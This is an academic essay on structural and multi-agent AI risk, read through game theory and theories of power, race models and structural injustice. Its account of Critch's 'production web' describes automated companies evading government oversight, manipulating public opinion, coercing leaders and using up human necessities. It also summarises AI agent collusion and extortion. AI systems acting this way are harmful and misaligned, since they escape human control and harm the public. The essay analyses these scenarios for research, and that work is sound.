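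In *Institutions and Social Conflict* (1992), the political scientist Jack Knight goes further and argues that institutions in general originate in distributive conflict. He rejects the idea that rules exist because they serve the group as a whole. The chapter *The Primary Importance of Distributional Conflict* asks whether an institution's collective or distributive benefits better explain how it arose. A benefit explains an institution only if some mechanism connects the benefit to what people were trying to do. On Knight's account, people with unequal power struggle to get rules that favour themselves, and institutions emerge as a by-product of that struggle, even when the rules turn out to help everybody.

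Who gets what matters for the remedies for multi-agent risk as well as for its definition. Hammond and colleagues recommend new infrastructure for AI agents, including identifiers and communication protocols, and expect private companies to have incentives to supply some of it. A shared protocol could prevent many failures and still suit one company's agents better than another's. Knight's theory predicts that companies would fight over whose agents it suits better. Hammond and colleagues come closest to this worry when they suggest minimum standards for interoperability, so that users do not get locked in to one supplier.

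### What the mathematics can hold

Krasner and Knight used much the same mathematics as the people they criticised, but to ask a different question, so their work is hard to use as evidence against game theory itself. Krasner states his case in terms of Nash equilibria and the Pareto frontier. Knight keeps rational choice and bargaining but, according to his book's series editors, drops the "welfare-maximizing postulate" of economic theories of efficient institutions.

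The bargaining example also counts against the omission claim, because weakening B changes the predicted split from 50–50 to 60–40. But the verdict is still that nothing has gone wrong.

Game theory has several other ways to represent unequal power, such as giving the parties different bargaining weights. If A's factor in Nash's product has an exponent of 2/3 and B's has an exponent of 1/3, A takes two thirds of what remains after each party gets its disagreement point. With disagreement points of 20 each, that again gives 60 to A and 40 to B. Here the likely cause would be that A had the better AI negotiator, not that anyone had changed B's alternatives.

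Threats and commitments fit in as well. Suppose B's disagreement point is 0 but B can bind itself to refuse anything under 50. A then does best to accept 50, since the alternative is 20. If A has bound itself at the same moment to insist on 60, there is no deal, and A gets 20 while B gets 0. Hammond and colleagues discuss this at some length, noting that the ability to make commitments generally strengthens the agent that has it, and that it helps extortionists as well as people resisting extortion. These ideas are old enough that Schelling (1980) was already looking back on them in a preface to *The Strategy of Conflict*, his classic book on bargaining and threats. He regretted that most game theorists had stayed at the mathematical frontier, and that journals for policymakers made little explicit use of even the most elementary theory.

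Cooperative game theory is the branch of game theory that studies coalitions. Suppose A needs one partner to earn 100, and either B or C will do. The Shapley value, a common rule for dividing joint gains, gives each party the average of what it adds to the group, taken over every order in which the group could form. A gets about 66.7, and B and C get about 16.7 each. If B and C form a union and bargain as one, A gets 50 and they get 25 each. The union raises its members' shares by half without changing the total. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023), a research agenda by two contributors to the Hammond report, mostly sets this branch aside but adds that it may still have a role.

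Their agenda also includes an example judged by a standard from outside the game. Two AI agents jointly provide a service, which is only as good as the weaker agent's part. Both agents care almost entirely about overall quality, but each has a slight incentive to contribute less than the other. As a result, the only equilibrium is the lowest possible quality from both. Conitzer and Oesterheld judge this outcome by the quality of the service, which they treat as humanity's objective, even though humanity is not a player. A modeller can equally well use an outside standard to judge how a game divides the gains.

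One way to do so is with a welfare function, which turns everybody's payoffs into a single score. If the score is the sum of the payoffs, the three bargains between A and B score 100, 100 and 95. If it is the payoff of whoever gets least, they score 50, 40 and 37.5. Compared with the first bargain, the second and third score 10 and 12.5 lower on this measure, which is exactly what B loses. Hammond and colleagues use "welfare" in one place for an aggregate measure of how far a group achieves its objectives, and add that they do not mean wellbeing. This leaves open whether the aggregate gives extra weight to those who have least.

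Folk theorems about repeated games raise the same question. Conitzer and Oesterheld explain that if players meet repeatedly and care enough about the future, a vast range of outcomes can be stable. The main condition is that each player gets at least as much as they could if all the others worked together against them. In the brake game, both firms might keep their brakes on in odd months, while only A switches its brake off in even months. A would average 3.5 and B 1.5. B would accept this if A could credibly threaten to leave its brake off for good, since B would then get no more than 1. The arrangement is stable, and it is on the frontier if averages over time count as outcomes. Conitzer and Oesterheld stress that folk theorems generally permit outcomes with high welfare, and that players must still choose among the many equilibria. B's dispute with A would be over which equilibrium to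 choose.

Recent work uses the distribution of power to explain institutions. In Baser and Le Fur's (2024) formal model of conflict, inclusive institutions can emerge and last only if economic and coercive power are relatively balanced. The model accounts for power, whether or not it is true to history.

Some critics think the problem lies in game theory itself, not just in the choice of model. In a blog post, the philosopher Robert Paul Wolff (2010) argues that anyone who applies game theory must first set aside "virtually everything that might actually influence the outcome". Balzer (1992) compares the two approaches in *Game Theory and Power Theory* and argues for what he calls a somewhat provocative thesis, that they are incommensurable, which roughly means that neither can be restated in the other's terms.

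Wolff's objection is too sweeping, because B's alternative partner influences the outcome of a real negotiation and Nash's formula includes it. But he is partly right, because the formula takes the numbers 20 and 0 as given. It does not explain why A was able to sign an exclusive contract, or why the law allowed one. A modeller can add an earlier round in which the firms lobby over contract law, but that round will need its own starting positions. Modellers can still count who gets what, but game theory is better at tracing the effects of unequal power than at explaining where it came from.

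### What Hammond and colleagues do with inequality

The Hammond report does discuss power, despite the charge that it ignores it. Hammond and colleagues list coercion and extortion among their main instances of conflict, such as threatening to reveal secrets uncovered by AI surveillance or hacking a rival's AI system to limit its resources. They fear that AI agents might deplete shared resources or make them inaccessible to all but a few powerful actors. They also describe how people with stronger agents, or more of them, could out-negotiate or exploit everyone else, and suggest that governments might subsidise access to AI.

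Collusion, one of the three failure modes, includes a distributive element. It generally hurts outsiders, so the colluding agents' gains do not excuse it. Hammond and colleagues explain the harm partly in terms of efficiency, since markets work well when firms compete, but they also mention the danger that firms in poorer regions will have to close.

However, the examples do not always fit the definition. Hammond and colleagues observe that ransomware works better if the attacker can credibly promise to restore the victim's data after payment. If the victim pays and gets the data back, money has changed hands, but nothing has been wasted except the effort that went into the attack. By the definition, this involves little or no conflict. Yet most readers would surely count successful extortion as conflict, and the heading "Coercion and Extortion" suggests that Hammond and colleagues would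 too.

The frontier test also affects how Hammond and colleagues use theories of fair division. They bring in bargaining solutions, which are principles for choosing a split, because parties who favour different splits may make incompatible demands and end up with nothing. A principle that always favoured A would prevent this as well as a fair one, provided both sides accepted it. They mention the literatures on social choice and fair division only in a footnote here, on the grounds that the leading approaches assume a central decision maker. But a regulator who sets the rules for a market of AI agents is rather like one. In their chapter on ethics, they do return to social choice, and to egalitarian ideas, for the case of a single AI agent that serves several principals.

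The test for whether a mixed-motive outcome counts as a conflict therefore leaves out power and inequality, although both appear in the examples, the risk factors and the chapters on governance and ethics. Someone who used that test to audit a market of AI agents could find the waste and still overlook a firm in B's position.

Choosing the Pareto standard is defensible. It needs only each party's ranking of the outcomes, whereas adding up payoffs or identifying the party with the least requires a common scale for comparing payoffs between parties. It also doesn't require 44 authors to agree on a theory of justice. But they could have reported more without a common scale or an agreed theory. In a case like the one with A and B, an evaluation could list what each party received and what each could have fallen back on, alongside the efficiency loss. Readers could then see B's 12.5 and argue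 about whether A had wronged B.

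## Can interacting agents stand in for social structure?

Game theorists use "structure" to mean the rules and payoffs of a game. Sociologists and political theorists more often use it to mean the positions people occupy in relation to one another, such as employer and migrant worker, and the power that some of those positions carry. Zwetsloot and Dafoe took the term from social science but explained it mainly through competition and incentives, which is closer to the game theorists' meaning. The distortion claim is that people then treat findings about payoffs as if they were about social positions.

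The two meanings overlap. If an employer can easily replace a worker who badly needs the job, a bargaining model can represent this by giving the employer a good outside option and the worker a poor one. Supporting the claim therefore requires a case in which positions matter in a way that the payoffs leave out or misrepresent.

### Why some people end up at the bottom

In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, the political theorist Iris Marion Young (2005) described structural injustice, a kind of wrong that looks a lot like structural risk. It arises when many people and institutions, pursuing their own aims within accepted rules, together put large groups under a systematic threat of domination or deprivation while giving others power or abundant resources. Everyone who takes part helps cause the injustice, but nobody directs the process or intends the outcome.

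Her main example is the clothing industry. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes from an importer, which ordered them from a Philippine exporter. The exporter hired a contractor that used many small factories, and these also sent work out to people's homes. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. Garment workers typically worked 10 to 16 hours a day in busy seasons, and their wages often came to less than 6 per cent of the retail price. A factory owner accused of underpaying them could plausibly answer that rivals would undercut anyone who paid more.

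This much is easy to model as a game. If two factories face the payoffs of the brake game, with decent wages in place of the brake, both pay badly, although each would prefer that both paid well. A legal minimum wage that binds both would solve their problem, and Young reports this as a typical argument for labour standards. She also counts incentives as part of structure, and observes that for each factory that shuts, two more are likely to open, so changing one agent would not remove the harm.

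But that game has no workers in it. Young points out that unemployment is usually high where sweatshops exist, and that peasants keep losing the means to live independently. So even a terrible job attracts several applicants, and whoever gets it has good reason not to complain. A modeller could add a worker with a poor outside option and correctly predict a low wage. But the model would take that poor option as given, while Young counts the conditions that produced it as part of the injustice.

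Domination is harder to detect from the payoffs. In Young's account, employers often threaten, fire or blacklist workers who try to organise. Suppose two workers earn the same wage and neither has had trouble with their boss, but only one of the bosses could dismiss a worker on a whim. A test based only on outcomes, such as the Pareto test, treats the two workers alike. A game that also lists what each boss could have done would distinguish them, provided the analyst examines the moves nobody made.

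It is debatable how much Young's idea of structure adds to older ones. The recurring example in her posthumous book, *Responsibility for Justice*, is housing, where many inoffensive decisions can together leave somebody with nowhere to live. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews compares her idea with John Rawls's "basic structure", the institutions that distribute basic goods such as opportunities and income. The reviewer could not see which of her concerns Rawls's theory was unable to cover. If the reviewer is right, a model that tracked how rules distribute goods would capture much of what Young means by position, though probably not the boss's unused power to fire people.

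### Winning votes, setting the agenda, shaping wants

Political scientists have long disagreed about where to look for power. In the early 1960s Robert Dahl studied who got their way in open disagreements over decisions in New Haven, Connecticut. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied that power also lies in keeping disputes from coming up. In a passage quoted in *Lukes on power* (2010), they attribute power to anyone who, consciously or not, "creates or reinforces barriers to the public airing of policy conflicts". Steven Lukes then added the power to shape what people want. These are the three dimensions of power. The first two assume that the parties' preferences conflict, according to SLCC Pressbooks, a college textbook.

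A small example shows which kinds of power a model with fixed players, options and preferences can represent. Suppose a five-member city council can ban tests of self-driving cars on its roads, require working emergency brakes, or continue with no rule. Three members like the ban best, then the brake rule, then no rule. The other two have the reverse order. The three win a straight vote between any two options, so the council bans the tests. This is power as Dahl studied it, and an ordinary model can represent it.

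Now suppose a mayor decides what comes to a vote, and she likes the brake rule best. She offers only that rule, and the three members vote for it because they prefer it to no rule. It passes three to two, and a researcher who counted votes would conclude that the majority had won. A mayor who preferred no rule could hold no vote, and the researcher would have no votes to count.

A game can include such a mayor without changing anybody's preferences, but the modeller has to know about the missing option. A modeller who took the options from the council's minutes would copy the mayor's agenda into the model. The brake game has the same weakness, because a ban on road testing is not among its actions. If people raise barriers unconsciously, as Bachrach and Baratz allowed, there may be no mayor to add, only a shared habit of not bringing up certain issues.

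A model with fixed preferences cannot show how power shapes what people want. Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power* (2013) quotes Lukes's suggestion that the "supreme exercise of power" is to make people comply by controlling what they think and want. Suppose the car firms' advertising persuades two of the three members that a ban would go too far, so that they now like the brake rule best. The brake rule then beats either alternative in a straight vote, whoever sets the agenda. An analyst who built a model after the campaign would find the council choosing the option that most members like best, and would see no sign of power.

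The firms may have had the better argument. To show that they exercised power over the council rather than merely persuaded it, a critic needs evidence about the campaign, such as what the firms concealed and whether members heard the other side. The anthropologist and political scientist James Scott doubted that dominated people adopt the views that suit their masters. He thought they mostly keep their own views and hide them. If he is right about a given case, fixed preferences are no obstacle to modeling it, since game theorists have well-developed methods for dealing with people who conceal what they want.

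Hayward (2006), in *On power and responsibility*, objects that Lukes separates power too sharply from structural constraint and so leaves out many unequal limits on people's freedom. She would judge power relations by how far they enable the people they affect to help reshape them. For the council, that means asking whether residents could change who sets the agenda. A game represents this only if it includes such a move for the residents. According to the abstract of their later debate, *Nobody to shoot?*, Hayward and Lukes agreed that political as well as moral responsibility bears on the study of power. They still disagreed about cases in which people are clearly constrained but no powerful actor seems responsible.

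### Does "structural" mean that nobody is to blame?

AI safety researchers have had a version of this argument too. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) wrote that most of the risk AI poses to human survival is structural, like climate change. He objected that "accident" absolves developers who should have known better and that "misuse" suggests a villain. He used structural language to hold developers responsible. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, he argued, but plenty of people would accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. He expected reckless deployment unless governments regulated it.

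Rohin Shah, later the first author of the Google DeepMind paper that defines structural risks, interpreted the word in the opposite way. He commented that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggested to him that "there was no specific person or organization that was in the wrong". Krueger called this a good point but still thought "structural" was often the better description. He seems to have worried that without it, people would tell developers to be more careful and overlook the incentives to be less careful.

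Other commenters also disagreed. Steven Byrnes noted that President Carter's commission on Three Mile Island had "accident" in its name and assigned plenty of blame. Rob Bensinger thought that talk of recklessness would fail because researchers who didn't feel reckless would assume it meant somebody else. In another reply, Krueger wanted to keep human extinction apart from AI's merely "unsavory" uses, because arguing about the latter "easily becomes too political, making coordination harder". For critics of depoliticization, this is a very clear example of setting political disputes aside for the sake of coordination. But Krueger did it openly and for a reason, and a comment thread is poor evidence of how most people understand these words.

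Shah's worry has some basis in published work. *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues*, by Schim van der Loeff, Bassi and colleagues (2019), describes structural risks as those "where no individual can be held accountable for the broader negative impacts". In its example, an AI platform forecasts that maize yields will fall by 20 per cent in a region that grows a tenth of the world's maize. Growers hoard, prices jump, and people who were already short of food suffer most. Yet the paper recommends that the platform's operator share such forecasts conditionally and only with suitable recipients, instead of selling them to the highest bidder. The operator evidently has a choice, and a regulator could hold it to account for that choice. The paper calls for new regulation, including liability laws, alongside its structural approach.

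The test for distortion is to replace the technical word with its definition. "The harm was structural, so no firm did wrong" then becomes "no single agent could have prevented the harm, so no firm did wrong". The reworded argument fails because a firm can do wrong by joining in a harm that would have happened anyway. The brake game doesn't support the excuse either. Each firm is free to leave its brake on, and the table includes the payoff for doing so alone, which is 0 instead of 1.

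How good an excuse that price provides depends on who pays it. In an invented example, a shirt sells for $20, of which the workers get $1, the factory owner keeps 20 cents as profit and the retailer keeps $6. Doubling the wages costs another dollar. An owner who paid it alone would lose 80 cents on every shirt and soon close, while a retailer who paid it would still make $5. Neither could end sweatshops across the industry, so by the what-if test both face a structural problem, but the retailer could have doubled the wages of the workers who make its own shirts.

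Young responds to such cases by keeping two ideas of responsibility. Under what she calls the liability model, one identifies the people whose voluntary acts caused a harm and blames or punishes them. She applies this model to the thugs who beat workers and the managers who hire them, but adds that their guilt does not absolve the multinationals that sell the clothes. Under her social connection model, everyone who helps to sustain an unjust process shares a duty to change it. This duty concerns future action more than past conduct, and people can fulfil it only by acting together.

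This responsibility also falls on some more than others. Young (2005) gives power over the process as one reason for a larger share. The Orange Pill Wiki's *Responsibility for Justice*, a summary of the later book, lists power, privilege, interest and collective ability. In the shirt example, the retailer has more power and privilege than the factory owner. The workers have the strongest interest in change, and Young thinks they share the responsibility too, though they may need outside support to organise. DeepMind's definition of structural risk has no such degrees, because it depends only on whether changing one person or one system would have prevented the harm. A company is neither, so the definition, read literally, could class a harm as structural even if one company could have prevented it, as long as no single person in the company could.

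Young, however, only partly supports critics who want to name culprits. She thought that multinational executives "rightly become indignant" when activists seem to blame them for conditions in the factories, and that blame mostly makes people defensive. Maeve McKeown, another political theorist, rejects this view of participation as blameless and distinguishes three cases. Structural injustice is pure when it builds up unintentionally from many separate activities, avoidable when powerful agents could reduce it but don't, and deliberate when they keep it going because they benefit.

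McKeown's distinctions would help with AI, because two developers can face the same competitive pressure while only one lobbies against a rule that would bind both. A game that starts after the lobbying shows the two firms in the same position. But a charge of deliberate injustice requires evidence of what a firm intended, and Bufacchi (2024), in *Where is the injustice in structural injustice?*, complains that McKeown does not analyse intention enough and assumes that power and domination are much the same.

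### Processes that survive a change of agents

Some AI safety researchers have tried to describe structure without starting from particular agents. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), with comments from Thomas Krendl Gilbert, describes a process that tends to continue whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. It can even be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to talk one person out of it.

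Critch's main story describes a "production web". Companies that automate their managers outcompete those that don't. The automated firms trade more and more with one another, governments lose track of them, and they eventually use up things people need to live, such as farmland and drinking water. Critch retells the story with engineers automated first, and again with banks that keep up by automating themselves. Each version ends the same way because competitive pressure to produce acts as a control loop that corrects for differences along the way.

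One can explain the disaster by what many agents did together or by the competition that drove them. Critch thinks both explanations hold, much as chemistry and biology both describe the human body. But they suggest different remedies, either giving every agent strong preferences against pushing humans aside or reducing the competitive pressure. *Agency and structure*, an article on power, similarly calls the divide between agency and structure false. Critch also links his idea to the sociological concept of a field, a social arena whose surroundings explain how people in it behave. Gilbert, commenting as tkgilbert, described the aim as capturing an institutional relationship between parts of society such as markets and states.

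Critch doesn't reduce politics to a payoff table, since all three dimensions of power appear in these stories. In a faster version, armed drones visit heads of state to pressure them into accepting a deal. In the slower ones, nobody can easily bring a case against the companies, because competition law is based on consumer welfare and their goods are cheap and plentiful. Automated organisations also run news sites that make the public like these organisations, and they give some homeowners cars and yachts so that they won't support regulation.

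The stories mostly lack conflict among people. Displaced workers receive "very generous retirement packages", and the eventual losers are humanity as a whole. In the restaurant example, anybody can walk at the front. In Young's clothing industry, the factories are just as replaceable, but seamstresses and retail executives do not swap positions. Even if a process works the same way no matter which individual fills each position, the people at the bottom can still come from the same groups every time.

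A related danger is that a process without agents can come to seem beyond human control. In *A conversation on power and republicanism*, Haugaard and Pettit discuss structures, such as private property, that seem less open to challenge because people regard them as natural. Critch treats competition as something people can change, and presents the task as mechanism design. His proposal does not specify who would choose the outcome the mechanism should produce, though he does want the people affected to be shown that a new mechanism is more cooperative than the old one.

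### Letting the agents change

Multi-agent research can also model changes in players and preferences. In selection models, for instance, agents that do well become more common. Suppose many firms play the brake game against random rivals each year, and the number of firms of each type grows in proportion to that type's average payoff. If 90 per cent are careful firms that keep their brakes on, these average 2.7 in the first year and the others average 3.7. The careful share falls to about 87 per cent after a year and below 40 per cent after seven. This happens without any firm changing its strategy, so the model gives a precise form to the competitive pressure Critch describes.

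Models can also let preferences change. Suppose residents' support for a ban on road tests starts at 80 on a scale of 100, the car firms' messages promote a level of 20, and each month support moves a tenth of the remaining distance towards 20. After a year, support is about 37. If the firms have very little reach and support moves only a hundredth of the distance each month, it is still about 73 after a year. In this model, the firms' position in the network gives them power over what others want, which is the power Lukes described.

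The objection that models cannot represent changing wants is therefore true only of some models. But letting wants change creates a new difficulty. The Pareto frontier depends on what the parties prefer, so an analyst has to decide whether to judge the tests by what residents wanted in January or in December, and the equations don't determine that choice. The model also takes the firms' reach as given, just as a bargaining model takes each side's outside option as given.

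### What "structure" explains

Defenders of models can ask in reply what sociologists explain by using the word "structure". Attributing low wages to unequal positions does not explain how the positions produce the wages. Young's clothing example does include mechanisms. Poor states compete for investment by exempting factories from tax and regulation. The lost revenue, together with pressure from international lenders to cut spending, leaves these states with too few means to enforce their labour laws. But she also holds that one usually cannot trace which actions cause which parts of the outcome, and this makes it hard to predict what a reform would do.

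The Notre Dame reviewer makes a similar complaint about Young's discussion of American welfare policy. One can agree with Young that large social processes shape people's prospects without knowing why people stay poor or which programmes would help them. Gentile (2024), in *Structural injustice in contemporary political theory*, credits the concept with "strong explanatory power" and notes its use for colonialism, gender inequality and climate change. This range of uses shows that theorists find the concept useful, but not that it predicts anything.

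Game-like accounts of structure also need mechanisms. Critch's story does not make clear at which step a company that still means to serve its shareholders begins to harm them. When readers pressed him for that step, he described a board that lets its automated chief executive skip consultations because rival boards have done the same. With that detail, researchers can look for real boards doing this and ask whether an agreement among them would stop it.

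Both camps could use the same kind of evidence to settle some of this. *Structural Injustice and the Tyranny of the Scales* (Sankaran 2021) uses historical cases in which people with similar motives got different results under different institutions. A game theorist does something similar by changing the rules while keeping the players' preferences fixed. Researchers could compare AI companies that face similar competitive pressure but differ in whether employees or outside groups can block a release. If the companies released equally risky systems at the same pace, incentives would explain most of what happened. If they did not, a model containing only the firms and their payoffs would be missing something important.

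## Is the AI race a coordination failure or a struggle over power?

People in AI often describe the leading developers, or the United States and China, as running a race in which nobody dares to slow down. The race can be read as a coordination failure, in which every developer would be better off if all took more care, but any developer that takes care alone falls behind. It can also be read as a distributive conflict over who will own and control a powerful technology. In that case, some racers would refuse even an enforceable truce, because they expect to win or because the truce would leave them in second place.

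An AI race can be both a coordination failure and a struggle over power, but the two interpretations suggest different remedies. Inspectors who could verify that everyone was being careful might solve the coordination failure without resolving the struggle over power.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the AI race mathematically as a coordination failure. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins.

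The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster worth 0 to everybody. A team that wins safely gets 1, and a team that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. A laboratory could be in this position if it knew its budget and staff but not how hard the problem is. Suppose two teams with µ = 1 and *e* = 1 are both fully safe at first, so each wins half the time. If one lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point, an expected gain of 0.01. It also adds a 0.01 risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, an expected loss of 0.005. The team therefore gains on balance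 by cutting safety, and the other team has the same incentive.

The cuts stop paying when both teams reach a safety level of 0.5. Winning is then worth only half as much, so the gain from a further cut falls to 0.005 and equals the cost. With *n* teams, the general result is

safety = µ / (*e* × *n*)

or full safety if that number is 1 or more. In the example the probability of disaster is 50 per cent, and each team can expect 0.25 from the race. Had both stayed fully safe, each could have expected 0.5. Both teams would prefer that outcome, so the race is a coordination failure.

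Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability, or everybody's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity halved | 0% | 56% | 42% |
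| Two teams, µ doubled | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity makes the race safer. So does a higher µ, which means that capability matters more and skimping on safety gives less of an advantage. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals.

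The three authors were surprised to find that the race is always safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that discovers it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader who can see a rival close behind has a reason to hurry. When every team's capability is known to all, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, so a team that is 0.3 ahead at full enmity has a safety level of 30 per cent.

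Armstrong and colleagues suggest several remedies, including building trust, sharing discoveries, merging teams and favouring lines of research where taking risks gains little. They present the model as simple. It has a single finish line, no regulators or customers, and equal enmity between all teams. Its percentages show the direction of each factor's effect and are not forecasts.

### What the racers are afraid of losing

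Most of the politics in this model is represented by *e*, a number for how much a competitor dreads a rival's success. A company may dread it because it would lose customers, and a government because it might lose a war. Sharing profits could reassure the company but would do little to reassure the government. The model uses *e* for both fears and takes its value as given.

At full enmity, a safe win is worth 1 to the team that wins and 0 to the other, so a safe win by either team is on the Pareto frontier. The teams share an interest in avoiding disaster but have directly opposed interests in who wins. The model therefore includes both readings of the race, as a coordination failure and as a struggle over power.

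The two problems also interact, because a dispute over distribution can help cause a coordination failure. If the two teams merge, no rival is left and the formula gives full safety, but it does not settle who controls the merged team. Suppose the prize can be divided. Each team expects 0.25 from racing, so each should accept any share of at least a quarter. A team offered a tenth would rather race, even at a 50 per cent risk of disaster. The teams could agree about the danger and still fail to merge because they could not agree on which split to choose between 25–75 and 75–25.

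People who have no team are missing from the model. Someone who would live about equally well whichever laboratory won has an enmity near zero, and would not accept any extra risk to change who comes first. The danger comes from the racers caring about who wins, which many bystanders may not care about.

Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on structural risk and now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, makes a similar point about outsiders in an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*. He explains that cooperation brings the cooperating agents closer to their own Pareto frontier and may harm anyone excluded. A merger of AI labs could make a disaster less likely but also create a monopoly.

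### Does competition leave a choice?

The race model takes competition for granted. Dafoe had tried to explain the force of competition in a 2015 article in a journal of science and technology studies, four years before he and Zwetsloot wrote about structural risk. He defended a version of technological determinism, roughly the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Scholars in the field mostly use the term to dismiss one another. In Dafoe's version, the logic comes from military and economic competition. Societies may refuse a useful technology, but competition favours those that adopt it, and over time this confines technology to fairly predictable paths. Critch applies much the same idea to automated companies when he describes processes that continue whichever agents take part, as discussed in the previous section.

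One example that accompanies the interview is Japan, which was deliberately limiting its technology when Commodore Perry arrived with American steam warships in 1853. Within 15 years the country had gone through the Meiji Restoration and was modernising rapidly. The example supports Dafoe, since a stronger rival did end the restraint. But the restraint had lasted for centuries, and it ended because the American government chose to send warships. A determinist would answer that some other power would have come eventually. That may well be right, but one case is not enough to show it.

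STS scholars object that belief in inevitability itself has political effects. *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities* (Dotson 2015) calls this belief a governing mentality, a set of half-noticed assumptions that steers political debate. If citizens think a technology is coming whatever they do, government's only remaining task is to help them adapt. Nobody has to vote down the alternatives, because they are never proposed. Dotson takes this idea from Bachrach and Baratz's work on power.

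His main example is American farming. In the mid-twentieth century, people who talked of "agribusiness" presented large, centralised, industrial farms as the next stage of progress. This helped to justify government efforts to create such farms and, later, subsidies for corporations. People who now want more local farming with fewer chemicals have to struggle against arrangements that this policy helped to create. Dotson describes this as a vicious circle, in which governments that merely adapt to technology really do let it govern, and the result seems to confirm that nobody had a choice.

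He adds that permissionless innovation, a related creed, leads to a similar result through a different argument. Its supporters admit that the effects of a technology are uncertain but want to allow it by default and deal with any problems later.

Dotson also observes that many promising technologies fail, so being able to build something doesn't mean people must. This does little to weaken Dafoe's theory, which concerns technologies that give their users a large competitive advantage. Dafoe also thinks people overstate how far early choices lock in a technology. Important ideas about neural networks arrived long before computing was cheap enough to make them useful, and somebody would probably have found them anyway once it was.

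In the interview, Dafoe responds to the political objection that people who talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as inevitable deprive citizens of agency. He answers that people who want to shape history should not be given "a naive model of what's possible". Some efforts are offset, as when a firm that slows down loses its place to another, so campaigners would do better to look for points where their efforts would have a lasting effect. He still holds that people can influence who develops a technology, how, and what they use it for first, and he favours international governance of AI.

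The reply answers anyone who would rather not hear about constraints, but it justifies only accurate accounts of them. The farming example suggests why accuracy is hard, since part of the pressure on small farms came from subsidies that legislators could have withheld. Anyone who tells citizens that competition leaves them no choice about AI therefore needs to know how much of that competition their own governments pay for, for example through defence contracts and support for data centres. Dafoe's theory allows for such funding and gives a reason to investigate it, since the funding would be one of those points where an effort might have a lasting effect.

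### Can talk of a race start one?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing yet, because it might encourage developers to cut corners and might make cooperation between countries harder. In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh went further and called the idea of a race for decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead that would let the winner dominate everyone else, a "dangerous fiction".

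Whether talk can have this effect depends on the game. In the brake game it can't, because each firm does better by switching its brake off whatever it believes about the other. The argument needs payoffs more like these, again made up:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here A prefers to hold back if B does (4 rather than 3) and to race if B races (1 rather than 0). Both sides holding back is an equilibrium, and so is both sides racing, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* to A and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so A does better by racing when *p* is below one half. A lobbyist who persuades A that B is probably racing will therefore make A race. Once B sees this, B has good reason to race too, which makes the lobbyist's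 claim true.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, greater enmity between teams, *e*, can also raise the risk. If speeches about a hostile rival raise *e* from 0.5 to 1 in a race between two teams that know nothing about either team's capabilities, the risk of disaster goes from zero to 50 per cent.

There is fairly good evidence that American companies have promoted such beliefs. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article by a journalist who had been working on a paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh, traces this promotion from 2017 onwards. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, urged the Pentagon to spend more because of China, and both won large defence contracts. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its suggestions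 for the Trump administration's AI plan and brought it into every proposal, including one to relax copyright limits on training data.

It is less clear that the beliefs are false. The article makes a good case that Beijing's published plans don't describe a sprint to AGI. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through ordinary industries. The five-year plan of March 2026 commits the government only to exploring ways of developing AGI. The government also hasn't gathered the country's computing power in one place, which a state programme to build AGI would probably require.

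On the other hand, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI, and a government does not have to publish its most ambitious plans. American companies would still have one another to race against if China dropped out.

Evidence that the talk changes behaviour is thinner. At a meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant remarked that the White House's AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails. Ó hÉigeartaigh describes the same mechanism, but this is a single remark. Listeners also do not always believe the talk. According to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later decided that the claim was a sales pitch.

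### Climate policy as a test case

Researchers have tested the two readings much more thoroughly on climate change. In the traditional view, countries free-ride. Each pays for its own emissions cuts while the whole world shares the benefit, so each leaves the effort to others. In a 2020 article, *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued that distributive conflict, especially within countries, explains climate policy better. A coal company and its workers stand to lose from a climate law, a maker of wind turbines stands to gain, and policy depends on which side is stronger.

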